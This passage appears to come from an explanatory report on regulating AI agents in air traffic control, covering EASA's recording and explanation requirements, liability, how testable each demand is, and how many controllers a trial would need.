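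In a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) still lists responsibility as a question for regulators to ask about advanced automation. It adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic. In Britain, the Law Commission has been examining liability as part of a review of the law on autonomous flight.

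### What the record should contain

EASA's demands on recording are among its most specific. Recording must start no later than the system does and continue for as long as the system operates. The record must preserve the order of inputs and outputs, reveal unexpected behaviour, and show when cooperation between user and system broke down. Investigators may need voice recordings or images of the workstation to identify such breakdowns.

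All eight controllers in Fennedy's interviews wanted reasons they could use in their reports, but a complete record of the agent's inputs and outputs wouldn't necessarily supply them. It might show that the agent turned aircraft A when aircraft B was 40 miles away, but that doesn't by itself show that B caused the turn. The record would also lack the controller's reason for refusing an advisory. Controllers could add a few words about this once traffic has eased, and Fennedy and colleagues suggest that developers could use such comments to improve the system.

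EASA wrote its requirements for accident records to serve official safety investigations, which aim to prevent accidents, not assign blame. The requirements do not address judicial or internal inquiries. A controller may welcome a recording that helps a safety investigator but worry about its use in court, so rules on access to a recording matter as much as its contents.

### Demands precise enough to test

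Most of the demands state a sensible aim without a level of performance that would count as meeting it.

| Demand | Can it be tested as written? | What a test would need |
|---|---|---|
| EASA: record the system's behaviour and the user's interactions | Largely | Rebuild a session from the record and compare it with an independent recording |
| EASA: give reasons on request | Only whether the function exists | A limit on how long the answer takes to appear and to read |
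| EASA: make sure explanations are valid | Not without a definition | Move the aircraft named as the cause, rerun the agent and see whether its decision changes |
| EASA: allow time for a veto | Not without a limit | A standard for how safely the controller can still solve the conflict afterwards |
| EASA: support shared awareness | Partly | Pause the simulator and compare the controller's answers with the agent's data and the true traffic |
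| EASA: choose the right level of detail | No | Limits on missed conflicts and response times in busy traffic |
| IFATCA: safeguard the controller's central role | No | A list of decisions that controllers must keep |

Even a precise standard could take many tests to verify. Suppose a regulator required controllers to stop at least 95% of an agent's faulty clearances. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance that 59 controllers would all succeed would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A developer would therefore need to test 59 controllers without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least that high. With one miss, the developer would need to test 93.

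Each controller should face only one fault, as in the Australian single-failure experiment, so the trial would need far more controllers than the 32 in MAHALO. A regulator could accept a lower standard, or combine a smaller trial with years of monitoring in service, but it would have to say how much uncertainty it would tolerate.
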